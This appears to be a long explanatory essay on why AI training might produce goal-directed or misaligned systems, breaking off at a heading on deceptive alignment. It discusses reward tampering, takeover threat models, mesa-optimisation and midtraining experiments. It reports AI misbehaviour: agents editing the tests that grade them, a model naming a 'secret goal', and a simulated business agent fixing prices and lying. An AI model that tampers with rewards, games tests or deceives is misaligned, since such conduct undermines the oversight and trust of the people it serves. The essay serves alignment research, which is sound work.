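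Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a paper in front of the box. Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the paper has a 1 written on it. The reward is 1, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, the agent does best by making sure the camera sees a 1 for ever. More energy can always make the camera a little safer from asteroids or from people who want to interfere, so the agent ends up competing with humanity for all available energy. The robot with the cauldron floods the workplace for the same reason.

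The argument rests on several assumptions. The agent must lack strong built-in convictions about which hypothesis is true, and must be rational enough to run the test when doing so risks little reward. An agent must also be able to gain that much power and to beat people in a direct contest. Each of these assumptions can be disputed, but the argument depends even more on its starting point, an agent that picks its actions to maximise reward.

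In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that RL does not generally produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reward strengthens the computations in a network that came before it. If a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen whatever led the robot to recognise rubbish, grab it and drop it in the bin. They strengthen computations about the button only if those computations were already influencing what the robot did.

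Turner argues that training which selects agents for getting high reward also selects them for everything that always goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward is equally selecting for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but it did not make that their main aim. He concedes that some RL algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but those proofs require an agent to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

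This weakens the argument that an agent would seize the camera because it wants a 1, but it does less to rule out interference in general. If an agent happens to press the button early in training, the update makes another press more likely. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it would do. But in some training the button is always within reach. A coding agent that can edit the tests grading its work gets a high *G*<sub>t</sub> for editing them, and the formula strengthens editing just as it strengthens good programming. The agent needs no concept of reward for this to happen. The essay also quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI might want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. Control would then be an instrumental goal of an agent that cares about something else.

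Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn a policy directly without training a model of the world to plan with. He also says he has not analysed what changes when RL starts from a pretrained language model. This gap matters more now than when he wrote, because frontier models all start that way. A pretrained network has been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders, so computations about them may already influence its behaviour when RL begins, and RL can then strengthen those computations.

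He makes the same point about supervised losses, which also shape a network without necessarily becoming its goal. This counts against the fear that a language model has a hidden goal of making its text easy to predict. It also means that a network trained on a harmless loss could still end up with harmful goals.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The prediction gradient ignores consequences because the data are fixed, but developers often collect new data after release and train again. By then, people may have acted on the network's predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Their example is a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They define the performative risk of a model as

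$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)} \, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

where *Z* is an example and *ℓ* is the loss. The distribution *D* now depends on the weights *θ*, just as the distribution of events in RL depends on the policy. Perdomo and colleagues say that any problem of this kind can be recast as RL.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a weekly forecast *p*, the probability that the town will run out of petrol. Drivers who read it fill their tanks early, and a shortage then occurs with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The newspaper starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains its model on what happened. The best-fitting forecast is the frequency of shortages, so each retraining replaces *p* with 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

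| Round | Published forecast | Probability of a shortage | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.392 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.435 | 0.248 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

Retraining settles at 0.5, where the forecast matches the outcomes it causes. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining would return the same model. The expected error rose in every round, even though each new forecast fit the recorded data better than the last. In the first round, changing the forecast from 0 to 0.20 reduced the error on the old records from 0.20 to 0.16, but once the new forecast was published, its error was 0.232.

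As a function of *p*, the expected error is 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*<sup>2</sup>. It is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0.20 when *p* is 0 or 1, so retraining has led to the worst possible forecast. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that this can happen in general, and that a stable model can be worse than the best one by any amount. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reaches a similar result for calibration, which means, for example, that events forecast at 50% happen half the time. Even a predictor that meets a demanding standard of calibration to the outcomes it brings about can have the highest possible performative risk.

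The slope of the error with respect to *p* has two parts. With *q* for the probability of a shortage, it is

$$2(p - q) + 0.6\,(1 - 2p)$$

The term 2(*p* − *q*) comes from how well the forecast fits the world as it is, and the other term from the forecast's effect on the world. At *p* = 0.4, *q* is 0.44 and the terms are −0.08 and +0.12. Retraining uses only the first term, so it raises the forecast towards 0.5. A procedure that used the whole slope, +0.04, would lower the forecast all the way to 0, or raise it to 1 if it started above 0.5. Ordinary retraining therefore does not steer the world towards predictable outcomes, even when doing so would reduce the error.

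The result depends on how strongly people respond. In this example, retraining converges as long as the coefficient on *p* is below 1, but it settles on the worst forecast only if the coefficient is above 0.5. If the probability were 0.3 + 0.4*p*, retraining would still settle at 0.5, but that would be the best forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions, though Miller and colleagues show that the earlier paper's bound on the distance can be too loose to be informative.

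Selecting among forecasters can reward them for how their forecasts change the world, even if each one learned only from records. Suppose a chain of newspapers runs slightly different forecasters in a hundred towns far apart, and every year replaces the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Forecasts near 0 and near 1 have the lowest errors, so they spread. The chain ends up either reassuring or alarming its readers every week, though nobody at the company intended this. Miller and colleagues, who treat stability as a shortcoming, propose doing something similar on purpose. Their method first estimates how the model changes the data, then picks the model that does best once that change is included.

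### Selection between learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested small learners to find out when they exploit their influence on their own data, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score, and hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. In the newspaper example, the incentive to calm readers is always present, and retraining keeps it hidden.

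In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step. If the other number has a variance of 1, this reduces the expected squared error at the next step by 1.

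Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never took this deal, so they passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly alters settings such as the size of the training steps. The loss stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed the test. Failures were more common when selection happened more often.

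The failures occurred even when selection took place after every step, which would seem too soon for a learner to gain from the later effects of its predictions. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner making the high prediction now was probably also making it one step earlier, and is already benefiting from that earlier prediction. They also tried an outer procedure that used REINFORCE to maximise reward, and it produced the same failures only when it covered more than one step.

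Their RL test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point in the current round but takes away a full point in the next. An agent that always defects loses half a point per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The agents' training counted only the current round's reward, so a short-sighted agent should defect.

REINFORCE agents did defect, as intended. Q-learning, an RL method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, with no selection between learners. An agent that mostly repeats its last action usually scores −½ when it defects, because it also defected the time before, and 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the time before. Its estimates pick up this correlation, so it can rate cooperation as highly as defection.

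The REINFORCE result shows that RL doesn't have to credit actions with later reward. A more recent method, MONA, builds on this. David Lindner, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2025), agrees with a description of MONA in which the AI receives two rewards at each step, one for the immediate result and one for people's judgement of how sensible the action is in the long run. The AI is trained to maximise only the sum of that step's two rewards. The foresight comes from the people who approve the action, and the AI gets no credit for setting up later rewards. So RL can be made short-sighted, and supervised learning can become far-sighted if it runs inside a selection loop.

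Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, a small network that learns by supervised training to predict which articles people will click. Showing a user an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the articles they saw came back more often. When 20 recommenders were selected by accuracy every ten steps, accuracy improved faster than without selection, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience often shrank to a single type of user. The extra change in interests appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a recommender must predict clicks fairly well before selection can favour its influence on users.

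The learners were tiny, and their worlds were designed to let them shift the data. The recommenders without selection also shifted their audience. The experiments show that the same loss can produce different behaviour when something selects between learners, but not how often this happens outside a simulation. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This reduced failures in the two small tests to near the ordinary level, but did not work well for the recommender.

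*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later work by one of the paper's authors, suggests giving the test to pretrained language models but reports no results. It is hard to tell the model what its score is. If a prompt explains the game and the model cooperates with its future self, it may only be imitating a sensible player. Alternatively, the model could be fine-tuned in the game with short-sighted RL. Cooperation would then be fairly strong evidence of a problem, but defection would be weaker evidence that there is none, because a model with harmful aims might recognise the test from the published paper and defect to hide them.

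### A memory that carries a goal

A learner may also have a way to influence its own future that nobody thinks of as an action. Paul Christiano describes such a case in Arbital's *Optimization and goals*. He imagines a robot meant to take actions its user would approve of, one at a time, without any long-term plan. It consists of two functions:

$$a_t = A(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = S(s_t, x_t)$$

*A* picks an action *a*<sub>t</sub> based on the current memory *s*<sub>t</sub>, and *S* updates the memory with the latest observation *x*<sub>t</sub>. People rate how much they approve of each possible action at every step in a recorded sequence of observations. Training adjusts *A* and *S* to maximise total approval over the sequence. The robot's new outputs do not change the recorded observations, so this is close to supervised learning, with approval scores in place of right answers.

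*A* cannot plan, since it only maps a memory to an action. But training rewards *S* for storing memories that are useful many steps later, so a powerful version of *S* would select what to store based on its long-run effects. On recorded data, those effects are limited to the robot's internal state. When the robot is running, its memories also affect its actions, and therefore what it observes next.

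In Christiano's first, harmless example, the robot falsely remembers that the user told it to write down some fact, so it writes the fact down and can read it later. It loses a little approval now and gains more later, when the fact is useful. In his deliberately absurd extreme, the robot falsely remembers an order to build another AI whose goal is to maximise the robot's future approval. It gets no approval while it builds the AI and a great deal afterwards.

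The story requires *S* to keep learning during use, or to generalise from patterns such as "forgetting where something is tends to bring a reminder". Christiano thinks a weak *S* would show no goals and a very powerful one might, and he does not know whether goals would appear before or after human-level performance. A language model computes values at one position and reads them at later ones. These values resemble this memory because training also shapes them by how useful they are later. The text is fixed in pretraining, so training cannot reward the values for changing it. When the model writes its own text, the values do influence what it reads next, but prediction training has neither rewarded nor penalised that influence.

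### Text that earlier models wrote

Language models increasingly learn from text that other language models wrote, and Anthropic's pretraining data for Claude Opus 5 includes some. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that consequence-blindness partly fails here, because the data are no longer independent of what models do. A reader objected that there is no self-reference, since the model that wrote the text and the model that learns from it are different networks. That seems right within one training run, because the text exists before the run begins and the gradient is computed with the text held fixed, regardless of its source.

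The loop runs from one generation to the next, as it did with the petrol forecast. A model writes text, people publish some of it, and the next model learns to predict it. Such retraining alone moves towards a distribution that reproduces itself, but it doesn't reward any model for where the process ends up.

Problems can arise when a network treats the text it is predicting as its own. Suppose that forecasting the petrol shortage with probability *p* made it happen with probability exactly *p*, whatever *p* was. Every forecast would then be calibrated, and retraining would not change it. A network that predicts what a copy of itself would write is in a similar position, because many answers would prove correct. The prediction objective does not favour any of these answers, so the one the network gives depends on how it generalises. The post reports that larger models often notice they are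 generating text, because their output drifts away from anything people write. Several readers doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration in a base model. Others said they had seen it too, but none of them provided a demonstration in that discussion.

When people choose which of a network's texts to keep, they add a selection pressure that retraining alone lacks. In the example with A and B, a network that learned from human text writes A half the time. Suppose people publish all of its texts that begin with A but only half of those that begin with B, perhaps because the predictable ones read better, and the next network learns only from what they published. It will write A two-thirds of the time. If this happens in every generation, the odds of A double each time, and the fifth such network writes A 97% of the time, even though every network was trained only to predict its data.

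## What a model learns by imitating people who pursue goals

Most of the text and actions that a network learns to predict came from people pursuing goals. Buyers haggle over prices, lawyers argue to win, and chess players give up a pawn to attack a king. A network that does not account for what these people want will predict them badly. Networks can therefore learn a lot about pursuing goals from their data, even though prediction training does not reward them for the effects of their outputs.

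### A model of many characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story completed by an Anthropic base model. Linda asks her friend and former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has wanted it himself for years, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a network has to represent what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know. It also has to represent what people want and know to predict a politician's speech or an argument on a web forum.

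On this view, a language model is a simulator that learns during pretraining to produce many characters, which Marks and colleagues call personas. It is like a novelist, who can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. The pseudonymous writer janus set out this idea in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. The persona selection model adds that post-training selects and refines one persona, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Even a base model can play a rough version of this assistant if its prompt begins with examples, as researchers showed in 2021 with fourteen sample conversations.

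Some of the evidence comes from traits that developers had no reason to train. Anthropic's short summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, mentions a Claude model that promised to deliver snacks to staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A human shopkeeper might say this, and most of the characters in the training text are human.

Goals can come from the text in the same way. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Stories about AI takeover often feature a machine with this goal, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged it. The test shows that a model will complete a sentence about its secret goal with one it has read about, but not that it was pursuing that goal beforehand.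 The model then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer.

Another of their experiments compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. The text describes a person who will flip a coin and then set one of two tasks. Heads means a simple probability problem, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, as though its preference between the tasks affected the coin. Across fifty variants of the text, the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%, which fits the view that base models are neutral simulators, at least for coins. The preference appeared after post-training, which used both supervised learning and RL, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of them produced it.

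Marks and colleagues are unsure whether personas account for all the goal-directed behaviour of AI assistants, or whether the underlying network could have aims of its own. However, if an assistant can use tools, a persona's harmful goal can cause real harm even if the network doesn't share it. If the persona decides to send a threatening email, the network outputs the command that sends it.

### Following a goal into a new situation

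The network that copied a ruthless trader could have learned either his aims or only the surface pattern of his trades. The difference appears in situations missing from the records. If a storm sank half of a rival's ships, which never happened while the company was recording, a network that represented what the trader wants and how markets respond could predict that he would buy up the remaining supply, while one that had only stored which trade followed which situation would have no basis for a prediction. An imitator that predicts goal-directed people well in new situations must therefore do something similar to their reasoning, which makes it goal-directed under the behavioural definition used here.

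The argument is stronger when the data are varied, because varied data leave fewer shortcuts. But it doesn't establish which goal the network will learn, since the same records usually fit several. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that the text a model is trained on earlier can affect which one it learns. Models were trained on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the specification in the documents.

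Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the same effect in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. The dispatcher can follow a charter, which sets rules for who qualifies and favours crews that have had less work, or it can pick the cheapest crew. They made two versions of a model with 110 billion weights by training it on 190 million tokens about one kind of dispatcher or the other. This step, between pretraining and fine-tuning, is called midtraining. They then fine-tuned both versions on the same 8,192 examples, in which the crew the charter favoured was always the cheapest.

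In cases where the two motives conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both stages of training used supervised learning, so the models had learned different rules from identical demonstrations without reinforcement learning. This answers the question about the trader for this simple case. However, picking a crew from a list is much easier than pursuing a goal for weeks, and most conditions had only one training run.

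The effect was also fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The altered charter model also chose the charter's crew less often as that crew's price rose. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. A few demonstrations of what a dispatcher does outweighed a very large amount of text about what dispatchers believe in.

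An imitator's goal-directedness is limited by the recordings it is trained on. A trader who becomes cleverer gets better at making money, whereas training makes a more capable imitator better at predicting the trader as he was when the company recorded him. If he later gives up trading, an imitator trained on the old records goes on trading.

### The case that a good imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter use this limit to argue that an advanced network trained by supervised learning to imitate people would very probably not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. They do worry about other kinds of AI, and have argued with a third researcher that a sufficiently advanced RL agent would seize control of its reward.

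No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that did both would be such a poor imitation of a person that anyone could easily tell the difference, but an advanced imitator by definition imitates well. RL trains an agent to be as competent as possible, whereas imitation learning trains it to be as human-like as possible, which is a safe target. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects imitation learning to fail this badly has to justify every step in their account of how it would happen. They examine six such accounts, most of which involve a subroutine inside the network taking over its behaviour. Whether that can happen depends on how optimisers form during training.

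Their argument also applies to over-optimisation. A network that imitates hospital managers will mostly propose what managers propose, such as Saturday clinics and day units, and will hardly ever delete the waiting list. But some managers do turn patients away to meet a target, and a faithful imitator would sometimes do so too. So the argument rules out only harm that no person would cause, and an imitator could still do the many harmful things that people do.

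David Krueger raised an objection in 2019, which Cohen and Hutter reconstruct as follows. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", and learning algorithms tend to favour simple rules. A network might therefore fit some of its data with the first rule and then apply that rule in similar situations. The optimal way to achieve almost any goal may include taking control of humanity to ensure success.

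Cohen and Hutter reply that the rule has to fit the whole dataset. A network that must predict people in thousands of contexts needs a model of people anyway, and adding "but in contexts A, B and C, act optimally for X, Y and Z" makes the explanation longer. The exception would not be needed if every action in the dataset were optimal, but people cannot recognise optimal actions in general, so it is unclear how anybody could build such a dataset.

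The strength of this reply depends on the data, as we can show by counting the bits needed to state a rule and correct its predictions. Suppose a network learns how drivers choose routes from records in which they always take the fastest road to the airport. A general model of drivers gives that choice a probability of 0.9, so correcting its prediction takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, per airport trip. Stating the exception "to the airport, take the fastest road" might take 30 bits, after which those trips need no correction.

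| Airport trips in the records | Cost with the general model only | Cost with the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 bits | 30 bits |
| 1,000 | 152 bits | 30 bits |

With enough records, the exception becomes the simpler explanation. Neural networks can learn special cases that appear often enough, although they do not literally count bits.

Cohen and Hutter's other reply to this case is that nobody has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world to be sure of reaching a goal. Even very thorough human effort, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, is nothing like that. They think the objection switches between two ideas of competence, one close enough to human behaviour to fit the data and another extreme enough to be dangerous. In the example, the network has learned to take the fastest road. A rule predicting that drivers would close the motorway to everyone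 else would be wrong on every record.

Ordinary drivers cannot close a motorway, so their records fit "take the fastest road" and "get there as fast as your powers allow" equally well. The two rules lead to different behaviour once the imitator has greater powers than a driver. The rest of the data helps to distinguish the rules because it includes people, such as police chiefs, who could close a road but rarely do so for their own convenience. This data helps less with powers that nobody has had.

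### Stories about hostile machines

Human text also includes many stories about machines that try to take over the world. In Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, an AI comes to see its situation as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story by acting it out. Cohen and Hutter note that Branwen considers this scenario only plausible enough to discuss.

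They doubt that it would begin by accident. The training data came from people on Earth, so a good predictor should give more weight to that explanation than to the idea that everything is happening inside a story. Somebody could cause it on purpose, as with ChaosGPT, a 2023 program that gave a language model the goal of destroying humanity. Even then, they argue, the network would be imitating a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the world. An author can write that the machine broke into every bank and won, but not much would happen if somebody sent the machine's lines to the internet as the author typed them.

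This seems right about takeover by a faithful imitation of an author. It is less reassuring about smaller harms, because lying to a user or disabling a monitor takes only ordinary skill, and stories can describe both in usable detail. The point about accidents has also become weaker. Developers now tell the model, truthfully, that it is an AI assistant, so it can reasonably use text about how AIs behave to predict what comes next. Marks and colleagues worry about this because many fictional AIs are bad role models. They also consider a subtler possibility, that the network simulates a whole plot, such as one in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt without ever planning to.

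Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a language model on text about badly behaved AIs makes it behave badly too. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic stories, news articles and papers in which AIs faced a temptation. The AIs gave in to it in the text for one model and resisted it in the text for the other. This synthetic text made up about 1% of the training tokens.

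They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 scenarios but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbook chapters. The results show how often each base model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that went against its developers' intentions.

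| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%. The model trained on extra stories about bad AIs did no worse than that, and the stories made no difference in unfamiliar scenarios. Removing text about AI lowered the rate, so ordinary web text seems to do some harm. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that the documents had not covered.

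Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on conversations and on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so no stage of training used an RL algorithm. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time on the scenarios with matching documents, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour clearly enough for later training to remove it. However, some versions given the bad examples only late in training stayed worse. The models were small, and choosing between two described actions is much easier than carrying one out.

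OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of the experiment on a stronger model and then added RL. It compared three versions of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini: one trained on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs, one on as many about bad AIs, and one on neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. Their scores on the original multiple-choice scenarios were still in the expected order afterwards, but closer together.

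In more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs usually behaved similarly, and on average both behaved better than the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding problems they could solve only by cheating, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may work mainly by making the topic of AI misbehaviour more prominent in the model, whether the AIs they describe behave well or badly.

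Baines and colleagues also found that the effect of the charter documents depended on the later training method. When they fine-tuned a smaller model on the ambiguous examples, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points. When they used RL on the same task, without letting the model reason first, the difference was only 8 points, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew with or without the documents. A version that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still picked the cheapest crew.

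So far, there is only weak evidence that stories about hostile AIs make models hostile, and the stories' effect fades in realistic tasks. None of these experiments gave a model the ability to take over anything, so they test whether a model acts like a hostile AI but not whether it could succeed in taking over.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

Cohen and Hutter's answer to Branwen depends on a human author's ignorance. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the training objective rewards improvement beyond the author's level of ability, because predicting a text can require more ability than writing it did. For example, a person can write "3,551 = 53 × 67" on a web page by picking two prime numbers and multiplying them, but a network that has read only as far as the equals sign has to find the factors of 3,551, which is harder. If the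 primes have several hundred digits each, a laptop can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product.

Text about the world has the same property. A scientist writes a results section after seeing the experiment, and a journalist reports events that have already happened. To predict either text perfectly, a network would have to predict the outcome itself. A network that models the world better can therefore always reach a lower loss, even if it already models the world better than the person who wrote the text.

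A network trained to predict text will not necessarily use all its ability. One that can multiply perfectly should still make mistakes when it continues a child's homework, because the child probably would. Training can therefore give a network abilities that the writer lacks, even while its outputs stay at the writer's level. To bring out the greater ability, someone has to supply a prompt whose most likely continuation requires it, such as two large numbers multiplied together, followed by an equals sign.

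Cohen and Hutter discuss a novelist who invents an AI takeover. A historian describing a real one would be different, because a historian can record a plan that worked without being clever enough to devise it. A sufficiently able network asked to continue such a history might have to work out a plan that could succeed. The risk seems small with present training data, because no such history exists and a text about an AI conquering the world is still most likely to come from a novelist. It also depends on whether prediction can produce the necessary ability, which is uncertain.

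Yudkowsky argues that if a network can simulate a person who plans, the ability to plan exists somewhere inside the network. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may need this ability, but only the somewhat lazy kind that humans have. They add that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan that something must then carry out. If the routine plans how to get computers manufactured by sending emails, somebody still has to send them. This is a good answer to the fear that the routine would act for its own ends. It doesn't apply to a plan made on behalf of the character the network is imitating, because an agent connected to an email account does send the character's emails.

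### Where the safety argument runs out

The safety argument assumes good imitation, and ordinary measures of imitation can miss rare failures. Suppose people in some situation never take a certain harmful action, but the network gives it a probability of *ε*. If the network is otherwise accurate, the extra loss per decision is

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon$$

If the network gives a probability of one in a million to an action no human would take, the loss rises by 0.000001, which no developer would notice. Over ten billion decisions, the network would take that action about 10,000 times. A system that regularly did what no human does would be easy to detect, as Cohen and Hutter say, but one that did it this rarely might not be.

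Most rare errors would be harmless slips, and taking control of humanity would require a long series of competent steps. If twenty steps each had an independent probability of 1%, the whole series would have a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup>. But the steps are not independent, because the network's earlier output becomes part of its input. After one ruthless act, the best prediction is that the character is ruthless. Marks and colleagues describe this effect in attacks that force an assistant to begin its reply to a harmful request by agreeing. Given that opening, the network predicts that the assistant is complying and continues the reply accordingly.

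Some situations also have no human precedent. No one has ever been able to copy themselves onto another computer, or had to decide whether to let a developer rewrite their values. The records contain no examples of what a person would do in such situations, so the network's behaviour depends on how it extrapolates. The successor scenario that Tice and colleagues used is one example, and the relevant text is largely fiction and speculation about AI. A cautious imitator might stop and ask a person, but ordinary prediction training does not by itself teach a network to do that.

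Even perfect imitations of one person may be dangerous in large numbers. If 10,000 copies each work a hundred times as fast as the original, together they do more than 2,700 years of that person's work every day. No human has taken over the world with a human's time and allies, but that is little evidence about what thousands of fast copies could do if they shared one person's aims and did not have to persuade each other.

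Finally, the kind of person the network imitates depends on the prompt. The training text includes tyrants and swindlers as well as nurses, and several of the tyrants seized countries. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with the goal of maximising its profits. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. Its training included RL, so we can't conclude from this case that imitation alone would be enough, but many people in the training text have also fixed prices and lied in negotiations.

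## Whether supervised training can build an optimiser inside the network

A network that imitates people can take on their goals. Some researchers also worry that training could produce a network with a search process and a goal of its own, even if nobody in the data had that goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) named this mesa-optimisation.

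"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A system can therefore produce good results without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its inventor did the searching for a good design. Many networks may be similar, because gradient descent searches for good weights and may produce a network that follows many rules of thumb and doesn't search for anything. But it could also find weights that make the network run a search itself. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective its search uses is its mesa-objective.

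### Why training might favour search

Rules of thumb work well when tasks are similar. When almost every task is new, it may be cheaper to build one general search than to tune a separate rule for each case. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training can supply *P* bits in total and has to cover *N* kinds of task, each of which needs a different policy. Training can spend *f*(*x*) bits on a search that contributes *x* bits to every task, and divide the rest between the tasks as rules of thumb. Each task then gets

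$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The search uses the same amount of the budget however many tasks there are, while the rules of thumb for each task get less of it as the number of tasks, *N*, grows. If the budget *P* is 400 and *f*(*x*) is *x*<sup>2</sup>, the best choice of *x* is *N*/2 until *x* uses up the budget.

| Kinds of task | Bits per task from rules of thumb | Bits per task from search |
|---|---|---|
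| 2 | 199.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 37.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 |

Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, and the *x*<sup>2</sup> term is only an illustration. But the argument doesn't require RL. Text from the web covers a huge variety of tasks, so the argument applies to pretraining at least as well as to an agent playing one video game.

They give two further reasons. First, training tends to favour simple solutions, and a short program that can solve any maze may be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze. Second, and especially for language models, a network that reasons about planning in order to predict people could reuse the same machinery to plan.

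There are also reasons to expect training to produce rules of thumb rather than search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be no better than none, so training may never produce a complete one. Search also takes time, and a network has a fixed number of layers to compute each output. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be easier for systems that can store intermediate results, as a language model can by writing out its reasoning.

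### How the internal objective can differ from the loss

Developers choose the loss, but they cannot directly choose a mesa-objective. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so training does not rule out any mesa-objective that leads to good outputs on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues use a maze example much like Turner's, in which every door is red during training. An agent rewarded for reaching doors could learn to seek red things instead. If the doors were then blue and the maze contained other red objects, that agent would skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

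A stand-in objective can even have an advantage during training, because it saves computation. For example, people avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would instead have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later.

Better knowledge can also make a system with a flawed objective behave worse. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot has the mesa-objective of reducing the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well while it wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt, but it no longer has a reason to clean once it learns that the dirt still exists.

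These examples are all agents that act for a score, and Hubinger and colleagues say they focus largely on RL. They say mesa-optimisers could also appear in other kinds of training, but don't work through a prediction example. The experiment with the trading dispatcher showed the same ambiguity in supervised learning, but picking a crew from a list doesn't require an internal search.

### Deceptive alignment

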